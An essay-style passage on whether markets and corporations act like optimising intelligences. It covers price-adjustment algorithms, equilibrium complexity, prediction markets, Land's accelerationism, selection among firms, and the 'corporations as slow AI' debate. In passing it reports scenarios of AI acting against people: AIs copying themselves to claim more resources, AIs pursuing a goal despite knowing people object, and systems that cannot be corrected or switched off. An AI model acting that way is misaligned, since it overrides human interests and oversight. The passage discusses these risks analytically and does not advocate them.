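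Real markets have no auctioneer who calls out prices and lets nobody trade until they are right, but prices can cycle without one. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports a laboratory test in which people traded goods by making and accepting offers, as on an exchange. Average prices settled down in the versions where the theory predicted they would, and orbited in the predicted direction where it predicted orbits. The experimenters gave the participants Scarf's unusual tastes, so the result doesn't show that real economies behave like this.

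Economists have also found conditions under which prices do converge. The best known is that all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that when the price of one rises, people buy more of all the others. *Stochastic Non-Tâtonnement Processes and the Attraction Principle* (2025) traces the proof of convergence in this case to Arrow, Henry Block and Leonid Hurwicz in 1959. Hayek's account of tin, in which users switch to substitutes and then to substitutes for those, is close to this case, whereas Scarf's goods are complements.

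In 1976 the mathematician Stephen Smale found a rule for adjusting prices that reaches equilibrium from almost any starting point, without assuming that goods are substitutes. It requires knowing how demand for each good responds to every price, which for 1,000 goods means a million numbers. Donald Saari later showed that any simpler rule that uses only present and past shortages will fail in some economies. This qualifies Hayek's claim that people need to know very little, because in some economies prices carry too little information to find the equilibrium.

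### Price adjustment as gradient descent

Cheung, Cole and Devanur (2013), in *Tatonnement Beyond Gross Substitutes*, identified a class of markets in which price adjustment is literally an optimisation algorithm. In these markets there is a convex function φ, shaped like a bowl, whose slope always equals excess demand with the sign reversed. With z for excess demand, z(p) = −∇φ(p), where ∇φ lists the slopes of φ with respect to each price. Lange's rule p_new = p + kz(p) is then the same as

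p_new = p − k∇φ(p),

which is gradient descent. The algorithm repeatedly takes a small step downhill, and developers use versions of it to train neural networks.

The earlier example of Lange's rule fits this exactly. Buyers wanted 100 − 2p tonnes and sellers offered 3p, so excess demand was 100 − 5p. The function is φ(p) = 2.5p² − 100p, and the bottom of the bowl is at p = 20. The factor k is the step size. When k was 0.4, the price jumped between 10 and 30 forever because the steps were too long for gradient descent to settle at the bottom. For these markets, Pasquinelli's comparison between Lange's planners and the training of a neural network describes the arithmetic correctly. But nobody chose φ in the way that developers choose the error their training reduces.

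With several goods, such a function exists only if the effects between them are symmetrical, so that raising the price of tea by a penny changes the demand for coffee by as much as raising the price of coffee by a penny changes the demand for tea. Scarf's economy fails this condition near equilibrium, where a higher price for good 1 raises the demand for good 2, but an equal rise in the price of good 2 lowers the demand for good 1 by the same amount.

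The favourable class includes many Fisher markets, in which buyers arrive with fixed sums of money instead of goods to sell. In 1961 Edmund Eisenberg showed that if doubling everything a buyer gets also doubles her utility, such a market maximises the sum of e·ln u over all buyers, where e is a buyer's budget and u is her utility. This is as close as a market comes to having a single fixed goal. The weights are again money, and they stay fixed because a change in prices cannot change anyone's budget. Cheung and colleagues proved that step-by-step price adjustment converges in some of these markets even when the goods are complements, as they are in Scarf's example. Prices in Scarf's economy fail to converge because people earn their income by selling the goods whose prices are moving, as most people in a real economy do when they sell their labour.

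### How hard the equations are to solve

Lange thought that an electronic computer could solve the planners' equations in under a second. Computer scientists have since found that how quickly the equations can be solved depends heavily on people's tastes. They use PPAD, a class of search problems that always have an easily checked solution but no known fast general method for finding it. A problem is PPAD-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for the entire class.

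Computers can quickly find the equilibrium of a Fisher market if each extra unit of a good is always worth the same to a buyer. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem becomes PPAD-complete if that value can fall in steps as the buyer gets more of the good. This is true even if supply and demand for each good only have to match to within one eleventh.

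Their proof turns a market into a logic circuit. Each variable in the circuit has its own good, with a low price standing for 0 and a high price for 1. Two buyers are enough to make a NAND gate, and NAND gates can be combined to compute any logical function. The market is in equilibrium only when the prices satisfy every gate. This gives some support to Owocki and Schmachtenberger's idea that prices form a world computer. But the equilibrium encodes the answer, and the proof gives no reason to think that trading would reach that equilibrium.

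Lange pointed out that a computer could imitate a market's trial and error. If trading always found an equilibrium quickly, the imitation would be a fast algorithm for a problem that appears not to have one, which is a reason to doubt that trading always does. Lange wanted to keep the market for problems that no computer could solve, but if the difficulty is that the equations are hard to solve, the market is unlikely to solve them either. The market may still have the advantage that Hayek claimed, since traders have information that nobody has entered into the computer.

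Work published in 2026 has mostly strengthened these results. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, studied markets where buyers will accept slightly less than the best bundle they can afford. They proved that the problem stays hard for some fixed degree of tolerance if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true. The conjecture is that certain circuits remain hard to solve even if a small share of the gates may fail. They also proved the converse for a broad class of markets, so any proof that the problem is hard for those markets would also prove the conjecture. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, report that OpenAI has since announced a proof of the conjecture. That proof would also complete a hardness result in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier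 of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), which concerns markets that match people with places or objects. There is a fast method if buyers will settle for half of the utility they could have had.

Recent preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude also report refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic puzzles. Deng and colleagues say the reported speed-ups are too small to contradict the related assumption that researchers use for equilibria. All of these assumptions would be false if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions was also easy to solve. That question is still open, and Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), tells readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

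Worst-case hardness results prove that finding an equilibrium is intractable in some markets, but real markets may be easier. An economy also functions without being in equilibrium, with shops holding spare stock and some customers unable to buy what they want.

### Betting markets that learn

Betting markets are the best evidence that markets process information, because the outcome eventually reveals who was right. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analysed traders who follow the Kelly criterion, which means betting the fraction of their wealth that makes their wealth grow fastest in the long run. Suppose a share costs £m and pays £1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the event has probability p bets (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on it if p is higher than m, and (m − p)/m against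 it if p is lower.

Suppose two traders have £50 each, and one believes the probability of an event is 0.8 while the other believes it is 0.4. At a price of 60p, the optimist stakes half her money, and her £25 buys 41.67 shares. The pessimist stakes a third of his, or £16.67. Betting against the event costs 40p a share, so his stake covers the other side of her 41.67 shares. The market clears at 0.6, which is the average of the two beliefs weighted by wealth. If the event happens, the optimist ends up with £66.67 and the pessimist with £33.33. If it doesn't, she has £25 and he has £75.

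These sums match Bayes' law, the rule for revising probabilities from evidence. Suppose a statistician starts out thinking each trader is equally likely to be right. After the event, the statistician would give the optimist a probability of (0.5 × 0.8)/0.6 = 2/3, which is also the optimist's new share of the money. When the traders bet on the next event of the same kind, the price will be 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67.

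Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders, with beliefs drawn at random, who bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of one half. The price closely followed the share of times the event had happened so far. No trader changed her beliefs, so all the learning came from money moving to those who had been more accurate. This is collective intelligence in a strict sense, since the group learned although none of its members did.

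There is also a guaranteed limit on how far the market's forecasts can fall behind the best trader's. Suppose each forecast receives a penalty of ln(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to what actually happened. The market's total penalty exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the share of the money that this trader had at the start. For a trader who began with half the money, this limit is 0.69 in total, however many bets follow. For one who began with a millionth, it is 13.8. The proof uses the fact that a trader who predicts better than the market gains money from the other traders, but can never hold more than 100% of it.

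The guarantee is relative to the best trader, so if everybody is badly wrong, the price will be too. It also depends on how people bet. When the simulated traders cautiously staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating and gave too much weight to recent events. Most markets, such as the one for tin, also lack an outcome like the one that settles a bet, so nothing ever reveals the correct price.

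The mathematics therefore gives much stronger support to the idea that markets process information than to the idea that they pursue a single fixed goal. In some cases economists can name the algorithm a market runs and prove how well it works. But a market has such a goal only under special conditions, such as when budgets are fixed and tastes are suitable, or when an extra pound is worth the same to everyone. Even a very accurate price is not a goal, since a betting market could have put the chance of poisoned water in West Virginia at 99% without anyone installing an incinerator. Because there is usually no overall objective to correct, reformers have to look for missing terms one at a time.

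### Economies that include AIs

The first welfare theorem holds unchanged if every AI is a tool, because tools have no welfare and make no choices. It needs extra conditions if AIs shop on people's behalf. Perrier compares the score that such an AI maximises with its owner's real welfare, measured on the same scale. If the two never differ by more than 5 points, the AI's purchase leaves the owner at most 10 points worse off than the best affordable one would, because the AI might overrate its choice by 5 and underrate the best one by 5. The owner can rely on this bound only if the 5-point limit holds for everything they could afford, including purchases unlike any in the AI's training data.

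The second welfare theorem is about choosing the weights. Under suitable conditions, notably that people prefer mixtures to extremes, any Pareto-efficient allocation can be a competitive equilibrium once the government has redistributed what people own. For the two people with 90% and 10%, transferring 40% of the property would give them equal weights, and trading could then produce the corresponding efficient allocation. Perrier (2026), in a companion paper also called *Post-AGI Economies*, lists seven conditions that this method needs in an economy with superintelligent AIs. Some are familiar, such as being able to verify that people got what the plan intended. The stranger ones include that institutions must settle which AIs count as having welfare, and have rules for AIs that copy or rewrite themselves. If an AI's preferences depend on the context, there must be a stable way to decide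 which ones count. Nobody may alter other people's preferences between the transfer and the trading.

The theorem shows that the standard method of proof needs these conditions, not that AIs will violate them. Human economies already struggle to meet some of them, since advertisers try to change what people want. The theorem doesn't affect the results about information, because a price can average the beliefs of machines as well as people. But it makes a single fixed goal for the market even less likely. Suppose a rule counts one person and one AI equally and gives each half of everything. If the AI then makes nine copies of itself and each copy counts too, the same rule gives the AI and its copies ten elevenths of everything.

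## Capitalism described as an intelligence that nobody steers (1994–2014)

In the early 1990s Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, began writing about capitalism and artificial intelligence as a single process. Marx had described capital as an automatic subject but left the thinking to its owners. Land expected machines to take over that thinking as well. His essay "Machinic Desire" calls the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space", which must build itself from what its human enemies own. Land's collection *Fanged Noumena* (2011) reprints both this essay and "Meltdown", another 1990s essay on the same theme.

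Land's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of feedback. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns the heating down because the room is too warm. With positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. Land thought that capitalism was mainly a positive loop, in which trade pays for better technology, which makes trade faster and more profitable, and the profits pay for more technology. On this view, economists who look for an equilibrium would miss the loop.

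In this process people are mainly components. Firms replace workers with machines because wages are a cost, and investors do well only while they maximise profit. Land thought greed did not explain any of this. He compared a financier trying to double $10 billion to a servo-mechanism, a device that corrects its own course towards a target. He thought automated finance was already replacing such people.

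Land also borrowed a comparison from the roboticist Hans Moravec. On one theory of the origin of life, DNA first formed on self-copying clay crystals, then gradually took over the copying until it no longer needed the clay. Moravec thought a similar change was under way, and in Land's version humans correspond to the clay.

Land therefore saw no point in trying to rescue the economy from capital. He regarded markets as the intelligence of the productive system, and compared removing them to cutting out a worker's cortex to cure false beliefs. His view resembles Hayek's defence of prices, except that Hayek attributed all the purposes in the system to people.

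### Testing Land's claims

The invasion from the future makes more sense as a description of people acting on their expectations than as a claim that effects come before their causes. In another essay, "Hypervirus", Land observes that companies sell products on the strength of what they will become, and that anticipating a trend speeds it up. An investor who expects thinking machines to be valuable in ten years will pay for someone to build them now, and if enough investors do so, the expectation comes true. Land called an idea that makes itself real in this way a "hyperstition". Guariento (2017) classes both "Meltdown" and "Machinic Desire" as hyperstitional texts, so it is reasonable to read them partly as attempts to bring about what they describe, and not to take their confident tone as evidence that they are right.

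"Meltdown" does contain one precise pattern, a series of thresholds through which it says culture is accelerating: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half the one before, starting at 256 years and ending at one, so if the halving continued forever the dates would converge on 1500 + 2 × 256 = 2012. The next sentence is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." The year 2012 passed without bearing this out. The essay also gives no measurement that would put 1756 or 1884 on the list, so the pattern seems to come from the arithmetic and not from history.

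Land's other predictions have a mixed record. Economists commonly expect firms to replace workers when machines are cheaper, but Land deserves some credit for expecting this to reach finance and intellectual work. He also wrote that the interventionist governments of the twentieth century had entered an irreversible crisis in the 1980s, but most rich countries still have large welfare states.

The critic Benjamin Noys first called this line of thought "Deleuzian Thatcherism", after the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, and later "accelerationism". According to Viewpoint Magazine's *The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* (2017), Noys objected that accelerationism misreads Marx as believing that technology determines history and that capitalism must intensify until it destroys itself. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration* grants that Land follows real tendencies of capitalism persuasively, but finds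 contradictions in his account that give reason to doubt that capital can break free of human subjects.

The theory is also hard to test. Land wrote in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* that "the auto-destruction of capitalism is what capitalism is", and if collapses confirm the theory as well as booms, neither is evidence for it.

Land later became a leading writer of neoreaction, a movement hostile to democracy. D'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* reports that tech billionaires have taken up Land's vision. A reader can accept the feedback loop without accepting the politics, because describing a process doesn't show that anyone should welcome it.

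Land gave a much plainer version in *The Only Thing I Would Impose is Fragmentation*, an interview with Bauer and Tomažin (2017). His version describes a filter, which doesn't need a mind. He said capitalism is "oriented against businesses" in the way that science is oriented against scientists. He meant that science works because experiments eliminate bad theories, whether or not the scientists are honest, and that markets eliminate businesses in a similar way.

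### Competition that selects without a mind

The economist Armen Alchian had worked out the idea of the market as a filter in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Economists were arguing about whether businesspeople maximise profit. Alchian thought that under uncertainty they could not, because every action has a range of possible results and nobody knows in advance which action will turn out best. But firms that make a profit, whether through foresight, luck or imitation, survive, while firms that keep making losses disappear. Competition can therefore fill an economy with profitable firms even if none of them tries to maximise anything.

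Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving would be on that road, and they would look as if they had planned well. If someone then moved the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded there would set off again. The pattern of traffic would change although no traveller had changed route. An economist who knew where the petrol was could predict all this without knowing what the travellers were thinking.

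The same reasoning applies to firms that grow at different speeds. Suppose careful firms grow by 2% a year and reckless ones by 5%, starting from equal shares of the economy. After t years the reckless share is

1.05ᵗ / (1.05ᵗ + 1.02ᵗ).

| | Start | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless firms' share | 50% | 70% | 95% |
| Size of careful firms (start = 1) | 1 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
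| Size of reckless firms (start = 1) | 1 | 4.3 | 131.5 |
| Growth of the whole economy | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.8% |

No firm in this example changes its behaviour or does anything to a rival, but someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the economy had come to prefer recklessness.

The speed of the change depends on the gap between the growth rates. If reckless firms grew by 2.3% instead of 5%, they would need almost 300 years to reach 70%. The change also depends on firms keeping their character as they grow, but a new chief executive can turn a reckless firm into a careful one.

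Recklessness usually has costs too. If accidents and fines destroyed about 2.9% of the reckless firms' capital each year, their advantage would vanish, because 1.05 × 0.971 is about 1.02. If the losses instead come as one disaster in the hundred-and-first year, reckless firms will already hold 95% of the economy. If the harm falls on outsiders, as it did in West Virginia, it may not slow the reckless firms at all.

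### Companies as the AIs we already have

In about 2011, people who worried about AI began to make the comparison themselves. *The UFAI among us* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), a post by Phil Goetz on the rationalist forum LessWrong, asked readers whether they would be less afraid of an AI that used humans as its parts, then said they probably already belonged to one. Goetz thought corporations were rather bad AIs, good at passing information down a hierarchy but poor at passing it up.

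Goetz was mainly interested in the values of corporations, which seek status, resources, alliances and power much as people do. He argued that they don't simply copy these values from their staff. If an Apple employee called Joe put his own goals into the company, Apple would try to make money for Joe, but it tries to make money for Apple. Goetz concluded that such values are a predictable response to competition at a certain level of intelligence, so AIs in a competitive environment might develop them too. This would not make the AIs kind to people. He thought corporations with human-like values would treat humans as humans treat cattle.

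Other users found several weaknesses. One pointed out that making money for Apple is an indirect way of making money for its human shareholders. Another noted that companies give each other nothing without expecting a return and are willing to merge, which most people would presumably refuse to do. If so, companies may share with humans only the desire for resources and power, which are useful for almost any goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that people who call corporations superintelligences rarely say the same of governments or religions. He thought the comparison drew effort from a neglected danger to a cause that already had millions of supporters. This is a fair point about motives, but it gives no reason to think corporations are harmless. One user replied that the corporation was still a great example of an optimisation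 process that is neither biological nor software. Goetz conceded that he had used "UFAI" "more for emotional impact than out of belief in its accuracy".

The thread also discussed whether natural selection applies to firms at all. One user cited Yudkowsky's essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, which argues that companies don't copy themselves faithfully enough to evolve as organisms do. Selection can still change the proportions of reckless and careful firms, as in the example above, because that requires only growth and persistence. But accumulating many small improvements into a complicated new design requires accurate copying over many generations. The essay is therefore a strong objection to the idea that competition breeds ever more cunning firms, but only a weak one to Alchian's argument.

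Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, made the case for corporate agency more formally. He used a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. He argued that a large company is a separate agent from even its most powerful member, citing Apple's removal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He thought Darwinian competition gives companies a drive to survive, which a robot may or may not have. He considered the risk of a robot takeover very small and worried instead that corporations would subjugate people without driving them extinct, as people have done with dairy cows.

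Kuipers's remedy was to give companies norms. People restrain themselves partly through shame and guilt, which a company can't feel, so he hoped companies could use the consciences of the people inside them. He argued that American law allows this. Directors may consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify it by the shareholders' long-term interests, although they must get the best price once the sale of a company is inevitable. He also disputed the claim that competition will drive responsible firms out of business, since irresponsible ones may be short-sighted and lose in the long run.

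But some of his examples show only that everyone gains when everyone behaves well. He mentions the story that Henry Ford paid high wages so that his workers could afford his cars. A firm that raises wages pays the whole cost, while most of the extra spending goes to other firms. Similarly, when a company with coastal property spends money on preventing climate change, most of the benefit goes to others. Such spending can help business as a whole and still put the firm at a disadvantage.

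The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in the blog post *Will Corporations Prevent the Singularity?* (2012), expected corporations to resist superintelligent AI. He thought that a public company pursues shareholder value, a much clearer goal than a person has, and that a technology which might abolish scarcity and money would threaten that goal. His argument depends on companies sharing an interest and being able to act on it together. They are instead competing to build the most capable AI, as one would expect if each gains from going ahead whatever the others do.

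*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* applies the usual argument about self-improving AI to organisations. Organisations pursue goals, outperform individuals at the tasks they care about, and hire analysts and buy computers to become cleverer. If that is enough for an intelligence explosion, one should already have begun. The post quotes a reply from Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of Yudkowsky's institute, that no organisation is better than humans at everything, and that the brains of an organisation's members have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse. The post responds that organisations also own warehouses of computers.

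Commenters then argued about diminishing returns. One cited research finding that companies gained less from growth than cities did, and another replied, "Yet they rule the world anyway." Humanity has grown enormously over centuries despite diminishing returns, so they don't rule out rapid growth. The more important difference may be that an organisation has to buy or hire what it needs to think faster, whereas an AI might rewrite the program that does its thinking.

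### Moloch

The best-known version of the argument about selection is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, whom Allen Ginsberg blames for the miseries of modern life in his poem "Howl". Alexander used the name for competitions in which people can get ahead by giving up something they value. Those who give it up prosper, and the others copy them or drop out. Eventually everyone is back in roughly the same relative position but without the thing they gave up, and the process continues until they have nothing left to trade away.

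In one of his examples, 1,000 fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month. If all of them pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farmers install one, they earn $700 each, but a farmer who then switches his off earns $999 while the rest earn $699. Others follow him, and once 400 have switched off their filters, the polluters earn $600 and the farmers who still filter earn $300. Even the polluters are now worse off than when everyone filtered, but any of them who went back to filtering would lose another $299.

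In another example, rats live on an island with plenty of food and at first have time to make art. Their numbers grow until the island can barely feed them, and then one sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any group that revives it dies out.

The stories illustrate different mechanisms. The fish farmers respond to an incentive, and a fine of $300 a month for polluting would be enough to change their minds. Art would disappear from the rats' island without any rat responding to an incentive, even if every artist kept making art until it died.

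Alexander also gave four reasons why the world is not much worse than it is. Sometimes there are enough spare resources that nobody has to sacrifice everything to survive. There are physical limits to exploitation, since a slave owner who refuses to feed his slaves will get no work out of them. Competition often rewards giving people what they want, because firms need customers and politicians need voters. People can also coordinate, for example through governments that enforce rules on everyone. He expected technology to weaken most of these protections, for instance by letting firms do without human workers.

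His own solution was to build a superintelligence that shares human values and is powerful enough to end such competition. The outcome would then depend entirely on alignment, because if its makers got its values slightly wrong, no rival would be left to correct the mistake.

### Whether the system wants what it selects

Alexander did not think Moloch exists. He wrote that picturing the system as an agent is useful because it shows how far the system is from being one. Other writers move more quickly from "competition favours reckless firms" to "capitalism wants recklessness". The second claim implies further predictions, some of which are wrong.

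In the example with the disaster in the hundred-and-first year, an agent that wanted growth would look ahead and give up some of it beforehand to avoid losing nearly everything. Selection can't do this, because only growth that has already happened affects the firms' shares. Individual investors and managers can see a disaster coming, but if they act on it and grow more slowly, they lose share to faster-growing firms until the disaster comes.

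An agent would also look for another route if its first one were blocked. Alchian's travellers don't search for the petrol if it moves, so different travellers get through. Real firms do look for other routes, by lobbying against a law or moving abroad, because they are agents themselves. An economy can therefore persistently resist reform without having a will of its own. The market as a whole also seems to lack the desires that List's definition of an agent requires.

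The distinction matters for AI because the two problems need different remedies. If a single AI has the wrong goal, its developers can try to correct the goal or switch the system off. But when the problem comes from selection among many AIs, removing the worst one only lets another take its place. Even a perfectly aligned AI could lose its users to a less careful one that got more done, so changing what makes a system spread would help more than correcting or removing systems one at a time.

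Selection also explains less about capitalism than its critics often suggest. It is weak where firms have market power, since a company with large profits and few rivals can afford to be generous, wasteful or careful for decades. DuPont could easily have afforded the incinerator, so competition can hardly have forced its executives to decide against one in 1984. Their decision looks like that of an agent with a bad objective, which is a different failure from the one *Meditations on Moloch* describes.

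Law can also change which firms survive, as the fine on the lake would. A rule that cut reckless firms' growth rate by three percentage points would remove their advantage, even if nobody's character changed. But the firms that have grown most also have the most money to spend on changing the rule. Kuipers worried about this, and asked whether people still had the power to rewrite the laws that created corporations.

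Finally, growth has paid for much that people value, including hospitals, schools and free time. One person who replied to Goetz suggested that an aggressively run Chinese manufacturer does more good than a billionaire who gives to charity, but was unsure how to avoid double counting. Even in the worked example, careful firms are seven times larger after a century, although their share has fallen to 5%. If careful firms stand for something like orchestras, there are more orchestras than ever, but if pollution grows in step with the reckless firms, it has grown more than 130-fold.

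## Corporations as slow AIs, and how they differ from a superintelligence (2015–2022)

Goetz and Kuipers compared companies to AI for small audiences. The comparison reached a much wider public in December 2017, when the science fiction writers Charles Stross and Ted Chiang made it within two weeks of each other. Elon Musk had been warning that AI threatened civilisation, and both writers replied that companies were already machines of the kind he feared. Stross used the history of companies to predict how AI would behave, while Chiang used companies to explain why technologists feared AI.

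### Stross's slow AIs

In *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross (2017) described companies as very old, very slow AIs, and so dated the invention of artificial intelligence to between 1553 and 1844. Until 1844, when the British Parliament let anyone register a company for a fee, founders needed a royal charter or their own act of Parliament.

Stross's argument starts from the fact that a registered company is a separate legal person, which can own property, make contracts, go to court and outlive all its members. He read out an eighteenth-century lawyer's definition to this effect and asked whether it sounded like a piece of software. A company can also replace any of its staff, much as a body replaces its cells, and even chief executives must leave if they damage the business.

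This shows that a company is artificial and separate from its members, but not that it is intelligent. Legislators can give legal personality to almost anything, as New Zealand did with a river in 2017. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), which asks whether AI systems should have it too, points out that a company's decisions ultimately trace back to human agents and shareholders. The case for treating companies as agents has to rest on how they behave, as List's did.

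Stross argued that every company has an overt goal, such as making electric cars, brewing beer or selling life insurance. He described Musk's Tesla as a battery maximiser and SpaceX as a maximiser of payloads in orbit. All companies also share an implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because a company without any goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. AI researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as money and survival, because these are useful for almost any goal. Companies usually earn revenue by pursuing their overt goals, but sometimes they manipulate the law so that they receive money regardless.

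Stross compared a company's need for money to a mammal's need to breathe. This weakens his argument, because mammals breathe only as much as they need. A family brewery that covers its costs can likewise stay the same size for a century. To explain why a company would try to make as much money as possible, Stross needs either owners who always want more or rivals who will overtake any firm that stops growing. He mentions both but doesn't say which is responsible. He also moves between revenue and shareholder returns, although a company can raise revenue while reducing returns. Uber, one of his own examples, subsidised its drivers to put other firms out of business.

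The car industry is Stross's example of a goal that extends beyond a single company. Mass motoring needs petrol stations, pipelines and access to oil, and Stross blames this need for the occupation of Iraq. Cars also bring jaywalking laws and sprawling suburbs, where buses and trams work badly, so more people need cars. Car companies pay lobbyists to get favourable laws, and policymakers can also have a personal stake. In the 1960s Britain's transport minister, Ernest Marples, owned shares in a motorway construction company while he oversaw the closure of many branch railways during a boom in road building. Stross thinks the car industry begins to look like a paperclip maximiser only when taken together with oil companies, road builders and accident insurers. He counts about 1.25 million road deaths a year as a side effect.

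Suburbs and cars could plausibly reinforce each other without anyone planning it, but it is harder to see a single goal in the whole collection. Insurers pay for crashes, so they have a reason to want fewer. Many people buy cars because they want to travel, so the death toll has to be weighed against the journeys. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths but also credits them with doing great good by supplying products and services.

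Stross's own history of car safety is also fairly encouraging. Brakes on all four wheels were optional in the 1930s, seat belts were not standard in the 1950s, and cars had no crumple zones in the 1970s. Regulators forced carmakers to change this, which they could not have done to a paperclip maximiser.

Stross gave two reasons why regulation nevertheless fails. Regulators need people who understand the industry, so they hire from it, and the recruits go on helping their former colleagues. His example was Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telecoms company Verizon, who as head of the American communications regulator had just voted to abolish net neutrality. Regulation can also come too late. The European Union's rule on website cookies would have been useful in the mid-1990s but arrived in 2011, when companies already had other ways of tracking people. Eight years passed between Uber's founding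 and a European court's ruling that it was a taxi service, which is too long for a taxi driver who has lost her customers to wait.

Stross expected the law to do even worse against real AIs than against companies, because AIs would change faster. His inference holds even if companies aren't intelligent. A court that needs eight years to catch up with a firm moving at human speed will be further behind something quicker. In 2017, Stross saw little evidence that self-directed AI was coming soon. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so that forecast looks wrong, and his point about delay has become more important.

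### Chiang's devil in their own image

Boing Boing (2017) reported that Stross and Chiang both saw technology leaders as projecting fears about their own businesses onto computers. This describes Chiang's view better than Stross's. Stross called Musk "mirror-blind" but still expected AI to behave like a company.

Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) begins with Musk's story of a strawberry-picking AI that keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought every technology start-up wished it could do the same, since start-ups want to grow exponentially and wipe out their competitors. People who tell such stories also assume that nobody will be able to switch the AI off, and he saw the same lack of outside control in the internet industry, which governments had barely regulated.

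Chiang used to find it odd that these imaginary AIs could solve problems beyond any human yet never asked whether their plan was a good idea. They lacked what psychologists call "insight", the ability to recognise one's own condition. He then realised that corporations are also machines without insight, and that they already surround us. The people who run them presumably have insight, but under capitalism they aren't rewarded for using it and learn to let the market determine what is good. Chiang concluded that Silicon Valley had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", because billionaires who stop at nothing assume that a superintelligence would do the same.

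Chiang considered the cynical theory that technology companies spread fear of AI to distract people from what they do with personal data. He rejected it because Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, who had the most to gain from the distraction, was not worried about AI. Chiang thought the fears were sincere but did not reflect a real threat. He was much more concerned about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He asked companies to notice the consequences of their actions and practise capitalism differently, without giving it up.

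Chiang's view of insight is hard to reconcile with his doubts about the danger. He says a superintelligence ought to realise that a planet of strawberry fields is in nobody's interest. But in his own account of companies, plenty of people can see the harm, and the company carries on because nothing rewards them for acting on it. DuPont's executives, for example, knew that the tap water was contaminated. An AI could likewise understand that people would hate its plan and still go ahead because its goal was to grow strawberries.

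### Alexander's reply and the answer to it

Scott Alexander, who had written about Moloch in 2014, agreed in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (January 2018) that companies and superintelligences resemble each other, because both are non-human optimisers. Evolution optimises for reproduction, politics for winning elections and capitalism for money. Facebook's employees all know that people enjoy spending time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to use that knowledge.

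Alexander objected to using the likeness as evidence that AI is safe. He wrote that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion power plants and that engineers will never build one. When two things share a mechanism, the existence of one is usually a reason to take the other more seriously. This agrees with Bartha's conditions for a good analogy. If companies do harm because they pursue a measured goal and ignore everything else, an AI that does the same should worry us more.

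He was equally dismissive of the charge of projection. As a psychiatrist, he had seen amateurs use it to brush aside real problems. For example, a woman says that her husband hates their children, somebody explains that she must unconsciously hate them herself, and the husband turns out to be abusing them. He argued that people can find such resemblances anywhere. One could suggest that Einstein imagined black holes in his own image, because he was a superstar who drew money and attention away from the humanities. Silicon Valley's billionaires also took up the worry about superintelligence only after Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky had developed it and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking had adopted it.

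Even if every billionaire who fears AI were projecting, that would explain only why they believe in the danger. The danger would still depend on what AI systems can do and what goals they pursue.

Several of Alexander's readers replied that he had misunderstood what Chiang was criticizing. They read the essay as saying that capitalism is dangerous for the same reasons billionaires think AI is dangerous, which supports the safety of AI only if one assumes that capitalism is safe. One reader added that the two worries belong together, because the companies most likely to build a powerful AI care mainly about money. These readers are right about most of the essay, which ends with an appeal to companies. But Chiang also writes that the fears about AI don't reflect a real threat, and Alexander's reply to that part is fair.

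Another reader complained that Alexander had given no reason to think that AI is dangerous. That is true of the post, though it links to an earlier one that does. Alexander answered that he would respond to an argument about AI itself if Chiang made one. Someone then pointed out that Chiang had written that superintelligence is such a vague idea that it could just as easily be a benevolent genie or a harmless mathematician. This is a reason to doubt any particular story about superintelligence, including the one about strawberries, but it would take a further argument to show that most of the possible forms are safe.

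### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Chiang and Alexander argued about motives and evidence, but neither examined how capable companies are. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* examines companies' abilities one at a time. Arbital was a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. The page has no author's name or date, but a commenter on a later AISafety.info article credits a more detailed comparison, probably this page, to "EY", presumably Yudkowsky.

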